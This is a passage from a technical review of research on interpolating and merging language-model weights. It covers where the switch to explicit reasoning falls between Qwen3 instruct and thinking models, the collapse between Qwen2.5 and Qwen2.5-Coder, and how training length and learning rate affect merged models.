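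The marker percentages are roughly consistent with this. On IFEval they are 1.6%, 69.9% and 99.6% at λ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), these are −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5, which are almost equal steps. The steps are less even on GPQA, where the log-odds are −3.2, 0.7 and 5.8. Three points are thin evidence, and elsewhere on the line the percentages are too close to 0 or 100 to help. But Yang and colleagues, who interpolated between the same 4B models, found that the main direction of variation in the internal activations at the marker that opens the reasoning had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. Meanwhile, the share of AIME'25 answers with explicit reasoning went from 0% at λ = 0.3 to 54% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.7.

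A switch of this kind also needs no new ability if the instruct model can already do most of the reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar argument. Its method gets a base model to produce reasoning steps by adding vectors to its activations at moments chosen by a classifier taken from a thinking model. This explanation would fit the middle stage of the 4B sweep, where the mixtures solve the same problems more often.

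Wu and colleagues separated the habit of explicit reasoning from its quality by interpolating only parts of the network. At λ = 0.8, leaving the feed-forward parts at their instruct weights cut the marker percentage on AIME'25 from 99.95% to 0.68%. Leaving the attention parts at their instruct weights had almost no effect on the marker percentage, but the score fell from 80.5 to 71.5. When they interpolated only the first twelve of the 36 layers, the model scored 42.5, below both the instruct and reasoning models, and wrote 32,151 tokens per answer. So a partial mixture can break down at a λ where the full mixture works well.

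### Where the switch happens

Wu and colleagues place the switch at λ = 0.4 to 0.6 for the 4B pair and 0.5 to 0.8 for the 30B pair, while Lan and colleagues place it at about 0.6 to 0.7 for both. Much of the disagreement arises because Wu and colleagues rely mainly on the marker, whereas Lan and colleagues looked at accuracy and token use, which can keep rising after every answer has the marker. In the 4B sweep, for instance, accuracy on AIME'25 rises by another 9.5 points and token use by almost 4,900 per answer between λ = 0.6 and 0.8.

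The two papers agree well for the 30B models. In Wu and colleagues' sweep, the marker appears in 1.5% of AIME'25 answers at λ = 0.55, 48.1% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. Lan and colleagues tested the same problems in steps of 0.01 from λ = 0.60 to 0.70, repeating each run 20 times, and found that most of the accuracy gain came between 0.61 and 0.65. The papers agree less closely at 4B, where Wu and colleagues saw most of the gain before 0.6.

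The switch also happens at a higher λ on harder questions. Lan and colleagues' 30B mixtures improved between λ = 0.60 and 0.63 on the easier AIME'24 problems, but started improving only at about 0.69 on HMMT'25, the hardest of their competitions. Yang and colleagues' 4B mixture at λ = 0.5 reasoned explicitly in 83% of its answers to school arithmetic problems, 72% on MATH-500 and about half on the two AIME sets. A λ chosen just past the switch on easy questions may therefore produce a model that still answers hard ones like the instruct model.

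To check another model family, Wu and colleagues interpolated between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on the same Llama base. The same three stages appeared, but the switch was spread over λ = 0.4 to 0.8. An abrupt switch is evidently not specific to Qwen3, though its width varies between model pairs.

### A long line without a collapse

Lan and colleagues had expected trouble with interpolation because the models' weights were far apart. They measured a relative distance of 7.9% between the 4B models and 3.8% between the 30B models, compared with only 0.55% and 0.64% for the pairs in two well-known successful merges of earlier 7B models. Nearly every weight in those earlier pairs differed by less than 0.002, whereas many of the Qwen3 differences were far larger. The Qwen3 differences were also spread densely over the network, with a distribution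 close to what two independent sets of normally distributed numbers would give.

Yet the mixtures' accuracy generally rose with λ, and their GPQA scores held up. Lan and colleagues conclude that there is no high-loss ridge between the models, but they too infer this from benchmark scores, not from the loss. The upper limit given earlier for the barrier grows with the square of the distance, so for models with weights of similar size, a line 13 times longer could have a barrier about 170 times higher. If there is no ridge, the loss along this line must curve downward very little.

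Lan and colleagues also dropped a random half of the weight differences between the same two models and doubled the rest to compensate. The resulting models had lost nearly all command of language. Dropping 90% or 99% failed too, although earlier fine-tuned models had still worked with 99% dropped. The researchers take this to mean that the change from direct answers to reasoning is spread over the whole network and that no sparse subset of the differences can reproduce it.

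The arithmetic of the experiment suggests a further reading. Write δ for the difference between the thinking and instruct weights. Each entry δᵢ becomes either 0 or 2δᵢ, which is δᵢ − δᵢ or δᵢ + δᵢ. So, starting from the instruct model, the damaged model equals

θ_thinking + (δ with random signs).

Moving the 4B thinking model's weights by 7.9% of their length is harmless along the line to the instruct model, but moving them exactly as far in an essentially random direction ruins the model. The small size of the step therefore can't explain why the models along the line still work.

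Selecting weights did little damage without the doubling. Lan and colleagues also changed the instruct model by replacing only the weights that differed most between the two models with the thinking model's values. Each weight then came unchanged from one model or the other, and the result worked about as well as an ordinary merge.

### Is plain interpolation better than other merging methods?

Wu and colleagues compared plain interpolation with several established merging methods. Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to an ancestor, TIES keeps the largest changes and resolves sign conflicts by vote, and DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. Interpolation at λ = 0.8 beat them all on the three benchmarks. On AIME'25 it scored 80.5, and the next best method scored 69.6.

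The comparison was uneven, however, because Wu and colleagues tried many values of λ but ran the other methods at settings taken from earlier work. TIES, DARE and spherical interpolation scored between 61.4 and 62.6 on AIME'25 with about 11,000 tokens per answer, almost the same as plain interpolation at λ = 0.5. Those settings apparently put the merged models in the middle of the switch. When Lan and colleagues varied the strength of every method, most gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and length, though TIES did worse at 4B. Their DARE merges were milder than those in the destructive test, dropping only a fifth of the changes. It is safer to conclude that merge strength matters more than the method, and that plain interpolation is simple to tune.

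Task arithmetic is the exception because it did break a model. The merged model scored 39.0 on IFEval and wrote 22,042 tokens per GPQA answer, more than twice as many as the thinking model. A merge stays on the line between its two parents when the task vector strengths add up to 1, so adding both vectors at half strength would have reproduced the λ = 0.5 mixture exactly. The result was very different from that mixture, so the merge must have used other strengths, which put it off the line.

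### Outlier activations

If a midpoint is somewhat weaker than it should be, part of the cause may be the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. In *Outlier Matters*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it. They call an activation an outlier if it exceeds five times the mean. Given the same input, the reasoning model produces larger outliers than its parent, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the two models' outlier patterns conflict when their weights are mixed.

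Two experiments tested this. In the first, dividing some of the reasoning model's weight matrices by a factor slightly above 1 before merging shrank its outliers and improved the merged model, as long as the factor stayed within a suitable range. In the second, reducing the merge coefficient in layers with many outliers lowered accuracy by 40%, while the same reduction in layers with few outliers had little effect. The layers near the beginning and end of the network had the most outliers. These results show that some layers matter more for reasoning than others. They are weaker evidence of a conflict, because dividing a matrix shrinks everything the layer computes, not just the outliers.

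The damage is also modest. Averaging the two models gave 52.6% over six mathematics tests, compared with 29.2% for the parent and 58.3% for the child, so the merged model scored well above the mean of the two. Each of the three proposed corrections improved existing merging methods by 0.6 to 1.5 points. All three together raised task arithmetic from 53.6% to 55.7%, and more than half of that gain came from solving two more problems on AIME'24. Yang and colleagues interpolated between the same two models, and the average accuracy over their five mathematics tests rose at every step, from 34.6% through 52.0%, 57.6% and 66.2% to 67.3%. However, at λ = 0.5 the mixture used ten times as many tokens as the parent on AIME'24 without solving any more problems.

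### What the training histories leave open

It isn't known whether the two models in each Qwen3 pair were trained separately from the same checkpoint. The original Qwen3 models could answer in either mode. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists their post-training stages as fine-tuning on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a stage that fused the two modes, more general reinforcement learning, and distillation into smaller models. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the 4B and 30B models got both modes from larger models, by supervised fine-tuning and by distillation on their own outputs. These accounts describe the original release, but the later 2507 versions split the modes into separate models. One could have been trained from the other, or both from an unreleased checkpoint.

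The 4B instruct and thinking models probably share much of their post-training, so the line between them starts late in that process. On the measure of difference used by Wu and colleagues, the two models are 0.027 apart, while the base model is 0.056 from the instruct model and 0.064 from the thinking model. If this measure behaves like an ordinary distance, two unrelated task vectors of those lengths would have left the models about 0.085 apart. Wu and colleagues suggest that the thinking model may descend from the original two-mode Qwen3-4B, but by their measure that model is much closer to the base (0.033) than to the thinking model (0.063).

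The line from the base model to the thinking model is more than twice as long on this measure, and Wu and colleagues tested it at only one point. At λ = 0.8, the mixture scored 67.7 on AIME'25, almost 13 points below the thinking model, but lost less than two points on IFEval and 3.5 on GPQA. They give no score for the base model, so these drops don't establish a breakdown. But mixing the same share of the instruct model into the thinking model, in place of the base model, did not lower the score on any of the three tests.

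Lan and colleagues suggest that interpolation imitates the checkpoints a developer would have saved while training the direct model into the thinking model. This would explain why λ = 0.8 can beat the thinking model, if the last part of training mostly made its answers longer. They acknowledge in a footnote that the developers used a different method. Nobody can test the idea on this pair without the intermediate checkpoints. Comparing the two sizes also can't show what lengthened the 4B line or moved the switch, because the 30B model has a different architecture, which uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token, and the developers have not published the number of steps, the learning rate or the amount of reinforcement learning for either pair.

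## How do training length and amount of data affect the line?

Unknown training histories matter less when all the models come from one run. Researchers can interpolate between the starting model and each checkpoint saved during the run, so that only the amount of training differs. Baumann and colleagues did this for up to 20,000 steps and found no breakdown. When they interpolated between released models separated by trillions of tokens of further training, the mixtures collapsed. The limit presumably lies between these two cases, but they are very far apart and differ in more than the amount of training.

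### A long fine-tuning run

In the first test, Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model that already follows instructions. They trained it on 99,000 worked math problems from the public MetaMathQA collection, 16 problems at a time, and kept 15 checkpoints between step 50 and step 20,000. By step 20,000, the model had seen each problem a little more than three times. They mixed each checkpoint with the starting model at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and ran the mixtures on the whole GSM8K test. Accuracy changed smoothly with λ for every checkpoint, with no pronounced dip between the endpoints.

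This is the most direct evidence that a long SFT run need not break a parent–child line, but it is narrow. MetaMathQA derives its problems from GSM8K and another math benchmark, so the test is close to the training data. The experiment did not measure other abilities or the loss. The later checkpoints also differ less than their step counts suggest. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, and if it was decaying to zero, as is usual, it had dropped to about a tenth of its peak by step 20,000. In that case, the sum of the learning rates over the second 10,000 steps is less than half the sum over the first 10,000.

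### The collapse between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder

The second test used released models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each size, λ = 0 was the Qwen2.5 base model and λ = 1 was Qwen2.5-Coder, a version with much more training on code. Baumann and colleagues measured coding with MBPP, a set of 500 short Python tasks, and general ability with the average score on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

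At 7B, the base model solved 63.4% of the MBPP tasks and the Coder model 68.8%, but the mixture at λ = 0.4 solved only 18.2%. On four tests of general ability, the mixture scored 43.8%, compared with 68.8% for the base model and 65.1% for the Coder model. Guessing would score about 31% on these tests, so the mixture's margin over guessing was only about a third of either model's. At 1.5B and 3B, mixtures also scored below both models on MBPP and general ability. Scores may be even lower between the tested values of λ, which were 0.2 apart.

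Output format is an unlikely cause here, though it probably explains much of the IFEval dip between the Qwen3 models. Multiple-choice tests like these usually compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model can't fail by writing its answer in the wrong place.

Wang found a related rise in loss at 1.5B. Moving a single transformer block of the Coder model toward the base model's version, with everything else unchanged, raised the loss on Wikipedia text by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of the 28 blocks. For the first block, the rise reached 9.09 nats. In four base–instruct pairs, the same test never raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. Moving all the blocks together raised the loss by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for the Coder model and a sister model trained on math.

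The far end was probably a hybrid of the two models, so these rises, like Wang's figure for Llama-3.2-1B, are not barriers in the strict sense. They do show that the two models' parts are no longer interchangeable, as one would expect if the layers now passed information to each other differently. Because the math model also failed, the cause is less likely to be specific to code.

### How large is the gap?

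The 20,000 steps of fine-tuning processed 320,000 examples, counting repeats, each capped at 2,048 tokens, so the run used at most 0.66 billion tokens. The Coder models trained on about 5.5 trillion, at least 8,400 times as many. Most solutions to school math problems are much shorter than the cap. If examples averaged 300 tokens, the run used about 0.1 billion tokens, and the Coder models trained on about 57,000 times as many.

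Ordinary alignment training falls in between. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the instruct models had two passes over more than a million examples of up to 32,768 tokens, followed by two stages of reinforcement learning. A million examples of the maximum length, seen twice, would total about 66 billion tokens, but a few billion is a better guess. Wang found no barrier on Wikipedia text between the 7B base model and its instruct version.

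| Line | Training between the ends | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct to math checkpoint | 320,000 examples, counting repeats | At most 0.66 billion | Smooth GSM8K scores |
| Qwen2.5-7B base to instruct | SFT on over a million examples, twice, then reinforcement learning | Probably a few billion for the SFT | Smooth loss on Wikipedia text |
| Qwen2.5-7B base to Coder | Continued pretraining | About 5.5 trillion | Collapse on code and general tests |

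The distances between the weights follow a similar pattern. At 7B, Wang reports a relative distance of 0.015 between the base and instruct models and 0.83 between the base and Coder models. The second distance is about 55 times larger, so under the upper limit given earlier, the barrier along that line could be about 3,000 times higher. Training that moves the weights by 83% of their own length has largely rewritten the model, regardless of which model it started from.

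### What else changed in the Coder models?

The Coder models differ from the fine-tuned SmolLM2 in more than the number of tokens. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a first stage of 5.2 trillion tokens on individual files and a second of about 300 billion on whole code repositories. The data was 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% math. Besides predicting the next token, the models learned to fill in a missing middle part of a file, using new marker tokens. How much each change matters is unknown, but the change of data may have been smaller than it appears because, according to the *Qwen2.5* report, the developers had already included Coder's training data in the base model's pretraining.

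Coder's exact starting checkpoint is also uncertain. Both families encode a token's position by rotating parts of the attention vectors, and a setting called the base frequency controls how slow the slowest rotations are. The Qwen Team raised it from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in the last stage of pretraining the base models, but Hui and colleagues report making the same change in Coder's second stage. Either Coder started from a checkpoint older than the released base model, or its developers set the value back and later raised it again. In the first case, the line Baumann and colleagues tested is a sibling line with one short branch and one very long one. Either way, both finished models use the same value, so the mixtures did not combine two position settings.

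Hui and colleagues do not report the learning rate for either pretraining stage. Developers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining, and training on 5.2 trillion tokens at the final low rate would have been a poor use of compute, so Hui and colleagues probably raised it again. Raising the rate again did not by itself increase the barriers in Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers. That result does not cover a high rate combined with very long training, and no experiment on these models separates the effect of the rate from that of training length.

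Most importantly for alignment, the Coder models on this line had gone through continued pretraining but not yet instruction tuning. That extra training used almost a third as many tokens as the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about interpolating between a base model and its aligned version, unless post-training grows to a similar scale.

### Longer training before merging several experts

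Experiments that merge several models at once also provide evidence on training length. These models, usually called experts, start from the same pretrained weights and each learn one task. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained experts for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged those trained for the same number of steps. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, for eight image-classification tasks and T5, an older text model, for seven language tasks.

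They trained all the weights of some experts and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for others. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, for each chosen layer. The layer's task vector is the product BA times a constant. The number of rows in A, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be.

The table gives the merged model's average accuracy over the tasks. The last column belongs to a remedy discussed further below.

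| Experts | Merging method | Best common length | 2,048 steps | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full | Simple average | 65.9 (2,048 steps) | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| CLIP, full | Task arithmetic | 72.7 (256) | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| CLIP, full | TIES | 75.8 (256) | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| CLIP, LoRA | Simple average | 65.4 (128) | 60.3 | 65.6 |
| CLIP, LoRA | Task arithmetic | 67.0 (128) | 61.1 | 68.0 |
| CLIP, LoRA | TIES | 66.9 (128) | 50.7 | 67.1 |
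| T5, full | Simple average | 65.2 (1,024) | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| T5, full | Task arithmetic | 73.7 (256) | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| T5, full | TIES | 75.7 (256) | 72.2 | 76.9 |

Most merges peaked early and then got worse, while the experts kept improving. From step 256 to step 2,048, the fully trained CLIP experts rose from 88.4% to 90.0% on their own tasks and the T5 experts from 78.2% to 81.9%. The same pattern appeared in T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. LoRA made the merges decline more steeply, although higher ranks reduced the decline.

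Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorized hard examples. They rated each training image's difficulty by how far the predictions were from the right answer after 32 steps. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. To measure memorization, they trained 40 classifiers per dataset, each with a different random selection of images left out, and compared the confidence on an image with and without it in training. This difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for hard images, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. The hardest 30% of images also made up more than half of those that an expert classified correctly and the merged model did not.

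This establishes that memorization happens, but it is less clear that memorization causes the damage. A model gets hard examples right by the smallest margin, so almost any disturbance would make it get those wrong first. Also, when the researchers removed the hardest 1% to 10% of images from training, the merged models got worse.

The evidence for interference is even weaker. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the share of large weight changes with conflicting signs rose only from 7.77% to 8.03%. Horoi and colleagues also report a more than sixfold increase in what they call variance, which they interpret as growing disagreement between tasks. But their formula averages the squared changes without subtracting a mean, so the result would rise just as much if every task moved the weights in the same direction. The increase mostly reflects task vectors becoming about 2.5 times longer. Length alone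 can't be the whole explanation either, because Horoi and colleagues chose the merging strength separately for each training length and could have scaled longer vectors down.

A side experiment suggests that some of the harm from longer training does not come from averaging. Horoi and colleagues kept the LoRA adapters separate, added a router to choose between them, and trained the system further on all the tasks. Systems built from longer-trained adapters still scored about two points lower than those built from shorter-trained ones.

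Simple averaging held up under full fine-tuning, perhaps because it is such a weak merge. Averaging eight experts gives

θ₀ + ⅛(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₈),

which is task arithmetic with a strength of one eighth. Task arithmetic with a tuned strength did better in every row of the table, so one eighth was probably too little, and longer task vectors would partly make up for it.

### Opposite results for Qwen adapters

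In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) asked the same question about newer language models and got a different answer. They trained LoRA adapters for math, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each adapter, they found the training step with the lowest loss on held-out data, called T*, and saved checkpoints from a quarter of T* to five times T*.

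Simple averaging worked best with briefly trained experts, and its scores had dropped 14 to 23 points by five times T*. TIES improved when training went past T*. On math with 4B models, simple averaging scored 64.8% and TIES 60.3% at a quarter of T*. Simple averaging fell to 20.3% at five times T*, while TIES rose to 66.7% at three times T*. The base model scored 61.6%.

Longer training made some merged models refuse more harmful requests and others fewer, depending on the model's size and the merging method. The TIES merge at 4B refused 53.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench at T* and 68.5% at three times T*. At 2B, the TIES merge's refusals fell from 36.0% to 16.5% over the same range. With simple averaging at 4B, refusals fell from 25.5% at T* to 6.0% at five times T*. Training a safety expert for longer can therefore remove most of the merged model's refusals.

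The two studies conflict most clearly over TIES. In Horoi and colleagues' LoRA experiments, longer training hurt TIES more than task arithmetic or simple averaging, with losses of 16 points on CLIP and almost 10 on T5, whereas with the Qwen adapters TIES improved. Kozodoi and colleagues say that the studies agree on simple averaging, but that is true only of the LoRA experiments, and even there the losses were about 5 points on CLIP and under 3 on T5. With full fine-tuning, Horoi and colleagues found almost no loss from longer training.

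Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their higher LoRA rank, 16 instead of 8, explains why the TIES results differ. Rank probably helps, but in Horoi and colleagues' tests a higher rank only made the decline smaller. The studies also differ in their models, tasks, number of experts and learning-rate schedules. Their ranges of training length do overlap, since 2,048 steps was about four times the average at which early stopping ended the T5 runs.

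The choice of merging strength may matter more. Horoi and colleagues tuned it separately for every merge. Kozodoi and colleagues report tuning it for task arithmetic but not for TIES, where they always kept half of each task vector. At 2B, their TIES merge at T* averaged 36.5% over the four accuracy tests, compared with 33.2% for the base model, 39.6% for task arithmetic and 42.2% for the separate experts. TIES apparently applied too little of what the experts had learned. If so, longer training would help by lengthening the task vectors, which may also be how it helped simple averaging in the other study.

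The size of the TIES gain is also uncertain. The reported improvement over T*, 2.5 to 8.7 points, matches the result of picking the best checkpoint separately for each test and averaging those scores. No single merged model achieved these averages, and picking the best of eight scores favors scores that are high by chance. By the same measure, task arithmetic beat TIES at 2B and 4B, which weakens the case for training past T* and merging with TIES.

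The collapse of simple averaging needs a different explanation. With five experts, each adapter gets a weight of only one fifth, so the merged model should stay fairly close to the base. One candidate is the way the averaging treats the two LoRA matrices. Averaging the products BA gives the true average of the task vectors. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiplying gives, for five experts,

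(1/25) × (sum of all 25 products BᵢAⱼ),

of which only five pair matrices from the same expert. The other 20 are products that nobody trained. Horoi and colleagues warn against merging the matrices separately for this reason and merged the products. Kozodoi and colleagues do not say which they did, so this is only a guess, but their code would settle it quickly.

Kozodoi and colleagues also measured the loss on lines between pairs of experts. The average barrier rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 nats at five times T*. They subtract the mean of the two experts' losses, so even this figure may be too high where those losses differ. A barrier of that size means the right token gets about 70% of the probability it would otherwise have. This loss is modest compared with the drop in scores from simple averaging, which suggests that merges of five experts can fail badly while the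 lines between pairs remain usable. The researchers attribute the experts staying in one basin to the low rank of LoRA, but they did not fully fine-tune any experts for comparison.

Neither study provides much evidence about interpolating between a base model and the aligned model trained from it, where there is only one task vector. The SmolLM2 run is a closer test of that case.

### Stopping the experts earlier

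If long training harms a merge, stopping sooner may help. Horoi and colleagues tried this with a stopping rule that adapts to each task. For T5, they checked accuracy on held-out data every 100 steps, stopped after five checks without improvement, and kept the best checkpoint. For CLIP, they checked every five steps, halved the learning rate after three checks without improvement, and stopped once the learning rate was negligible.

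The T5 experts that stopped early, after 485 steps on average, were as accurate as those trained for 2,048. Merging the early-stopped experts raised accuracy from 70.1% to 75.0% with task arithmetic and from 72.2% to 76.9% with TIES. Both results also beat the best result from training on every task for the same number of steps. With CLIP adapters, early stopping raised the TIES merge from 50.7% to 67.1%. Only simple averaging of fully trained models got slightly worse, as one would expect if it depends on long task vectors.

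A stricter stopping rule for T5, which ended training after 269 steps on average, produced weaker experts but merges that performed nearly the same. The exact stopping point therefore seems to matter little if it is near the plateau. But people who merge released models can't choose the stopping point, because developers usually publish only the final checkpoint. Horoi and colleagues recommend publishing at least one intermediate checkpoint, taken when held-out accuracy starts to level off.

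### Keeping only part of each update

Interpolation can also be part of training itself. Baumann and colleagues study a model that learns from one kind of data for a while, then from another. After each stretch, they compute the task vector Δ of that stretch alone and move the model only part of the way:

θ_next = θ + λΔ.

Training on the next kind of data continues from the interpolated weights. The method also interpolates the optimizer's running averages with the same λ. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary training. The aim is to learn from each stretch of training while forgetting less of what came before.

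This differs from training with a smaller learning rate. Suppose a stretch has several steps with learning rate η. To second order, plain gradient descent gives

Δ ≈ −ηG + η²C,

where G is the sum of the gradients at the starting weights. C corrects for the fact that each later step starts from weights that earlier steps have already moved. Scaling the finished update multiplies both terms by λ. Training with learning rate λη instead multiplies the first by λ and the second by λ². At λ = 0.6, the scaled update keeps 60% of the correction and the slower run keeps 36%.

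In the main test, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained on ten kinds of text. When each kind came in one block of 512 batches, full updates improved the model's predictions by 0.386 bits per token, averaged over all ten kinds and over the points where the data switched. Keeping 60% of each update improved them by 0.463 bits, and lowering the learning rate to 60% improved them by 0.412. When the kind of text changed after every batch, full updates were best, so the benefit of keeping only part of each update comes from long stretches on one kind of text.

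Partial updates also helped in post-training. In the puzzle experiments with a 3B Qwen2.5 model, SFT in stretches of 32 examples raised the share of puzzles solved in at least one of four attempts by 41.5 points with λ = 0.4, compared with 30.4 points with full updates. With reinforcement learning, λ = 0.6 was best for both stretch lengths tested. The gain in SFT came largely from recovering skill on the other puzzles, which reinforcement learning had damaged much less.

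Another experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model on 200 books, one after another. The best partial-update setting improved predictions on other books by 12.1% more than full updates did at their best learning rate. At the lowest learning rate, partial updates made the result worse, presumably because the full updates were already small enough.

The quadratic model mentioned earlier explains some of this. If g is the gradient of the average loss over all kinds of data and H its curvature, the best fraction is

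λ* = −gᵀΔ / ΔᵀHΔ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If longer training only lengthens Δ without turning it, doubling the length halves λ*. The experiments fit this only in part. When a model learned six users' style preferences, the best λ did fall, from 0.4 to 0.2, as the stretches grew. But when Baumann and colleagues trained a GPT-2-sized network from random weights, it rose from 0.6 for shorter stretches to 0.8 for the longest. There, a long stretch on one kind of text also taught the network things that were useful for the others, so discarding more of it would have been wasteful.

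Thoroughly shuffled data still beat every partial-update setting in that experiment, so partial updates mainly help when data arrives in blocks. The experiment is also relevant to training length. Its longest stretches contained about 1.1 billion tokens of a single kind of text, at a learning rate 100 times the peak rate in the SmolLM2 run. Models 80% of the way along the resulting lines still beat full updates on average.

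## Does a large learning rate break it?

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. In image classifiers and very small language models, fairly high rates make separately trained models easier to average, and harm appears only near the rate at which training itself goes wrong. These tests interpolated between sibling models or summed task vectors, and nobody seems to have repeated them on a large base model and the aligned model trained from it.

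### Noise from the learning rate and the batch

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so every step contains some random error. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, measure this noise by

S = η / (B(1 − μ)),

where B is the batch size and μ is the momentum, the fraction of the previous movement that carries over into the next step. With η = 0.1, B = 128 and μ = 0.9, S is 0.1/12.8, or about 0.0078. Doubling the learning rate to 0.2 gives 0.2/12.8, and halving the batch to 64 gives 0.1/6.4. Both are about 0.0156, so the two changes have the same effect on S.

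To see how noise affects merging, Zhang and colleagues trained networks at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints. They trained two copies of each checkpoint further while lowering the learning rate, then averaged their weights. The gain is the merged model's accuracy minus that of a single model. A gain near zero means that merging did not help, but it does not count as a breakdown.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, merging gave a median gain of 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2 and 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01. Single models reached about 75% accuracy at either rate, so one could not tell from accuracy which would merge better. Even larger rates made merging unstable or caused it to fail.

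The effect of a higher learning rate on the gain depends on the batch size. Raising the rate lowered the gain with batches of 16 but raised it with batches of 128 or 256. Plotted against S, the curves line up, and the gain rises with noise, peaks and then falls. Small batches are already noisy, so a higher rate pushes them past the peak. The same pattern appeared in 1,220 merges of a different image network, and changing only the batch size or the momentum had the expected effect.

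Weight decay also matters in networks with normalization layers, although it is not in the formula. If all the weights before such a layer grow by the same factor, the network's output stays the same. But as those weights grow, a step of a given size changes the network less, and the training noise fades. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the strongest decay in the main comparison gave a median gain of 1.2 points, against 0.5 for weaker settings. Weight decay made no clear difference in a simple network without normalization, and excessive decay ruined both the single models and the merge.

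Ordinary fine-tuning may be too short for this to matter. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ_wd per step, where η is the learning rate and λ_wd is the decay strength. With η = 0.00001 and λ_wd = 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the weights by only 0.1%.

### Why the gain rises and then falls

The convex bowl described earlier suggests a simple reason for the rise. At the midpoint between two models, the formula gives

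average loss of the two ends − midpoint loss = ⅛dᵀHd,

where d is the difference between their weights and H holds the curvatures. Two models that stop at almost the same place have nothing to gain from averaging. If noise leaves them twice as far apart on opposite sides of the bowl, the gain is four times as large. This works only while both are in the same bowl.

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, found evidence for such a bowl in small image networks. They trained at one fixed learning rate, then continued from the same point at various low rates. When the first rate was just too high for training to converge, the finished models were accurate, close together and linearly connected. The researchers suggest that training had been bouncing between the walls of a bowl with good solutions at the bottom. When the first rate was much higher,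 the finished models were worse and farther apart, with a barrier in training error between them.

A stability limit helps explain the harm. In a valley with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. The distance grows once η exceeds 2/h. If h = 10, any rate above 0.2 pushes the model out of the valley, and it may settle in another one.

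Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a different problem when the first learning rate was very low. A network trained this way stayed in one minimum, but training it afterwards at a much higher rate could move it to another, separated by a high barrier from models fine-tuned at a low rate. Many language models finish pretraining at a very low rate, so the jump in rate at the start of post-training could matter as well as the rate itself, though nobody has shown this for language models.

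When Zhang and colleagues measured the largest curvatures directly, the high-rate solutions were in sharper minima. This counts against flatness, an alternative explanation that they also use and that is popular because high rates often lead to wide, flat minima. The result is consistent with the bowl formula, in which higher curvature along d increases the gain. They also found that noisier training made the internal features of the two copies less alike, which fits the idea that averaging helps when the models have learned somewhat different things.

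The fall after the peak can occur without a barrier. In plots of the ResNet-18 loss, the region between the two models was still broad and flat at high noise, but averaging them no longer helped.

### Small language models and CLIP

Zhang and colleagues also trained a two-layer language model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. A learning rate of 0.001 gave a larger merging gain than 0.0001, even when the models compared had about the same loss, and weight decay increased the gain further. They separately trained six-layer models on Wikipedia text from different random weights. Higher learning rates tended to lower the barriers between these models, but no mixture had a lower loss than the models it came from.

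The CLIP tests are closer to post-training because they start from a pretrained model. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on satellite photographs, the gain from merging two copies was four times as large at a learning rate of 0.0001 as at 0.000001. But the highest rate also produced the worst single models, which left more room for improvement. The best merged model came from a moderate rate, 0.00003.

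Merging models trained on two different tasks, satellite photographs and aerial scenes, also worked best at a learning rate of 0.00003. The merged model kept on average 85.9% of the specialists' accuracy with task arithmetic and 88.0% with TIES. Specialists trained at higher rates were less compatible with those trained at other rates, and those trained at 0.0001 were the least compatible. Part of the reason may be that the task vectors differ in length. If both get the same merging strength, the longer one has more influence, so separate strengths might restore some of the lost compatibility.

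One of these experiments comes fairly close to a parent–child line. The merged weights were

θ_base + α(τ₁ + τ₂),

so α = 0.5 gives the midpoint of the two siblings, and lowering α to zero leads straight back to the base model. For an image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, higher rates made accuracy less sensitive to α, up to the point of instability. When the "base" was instead a checkpoint from the middle of training on CIFAR-10 itself, higher rates made accuracy more sensitive. That checkpoint came straight from training at a constant high rate, so it may still have been high on the wall of its valley. Aligned language models usually start from a finished base model, which makes the first result the more relevant one.

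### Lines that start from random weights

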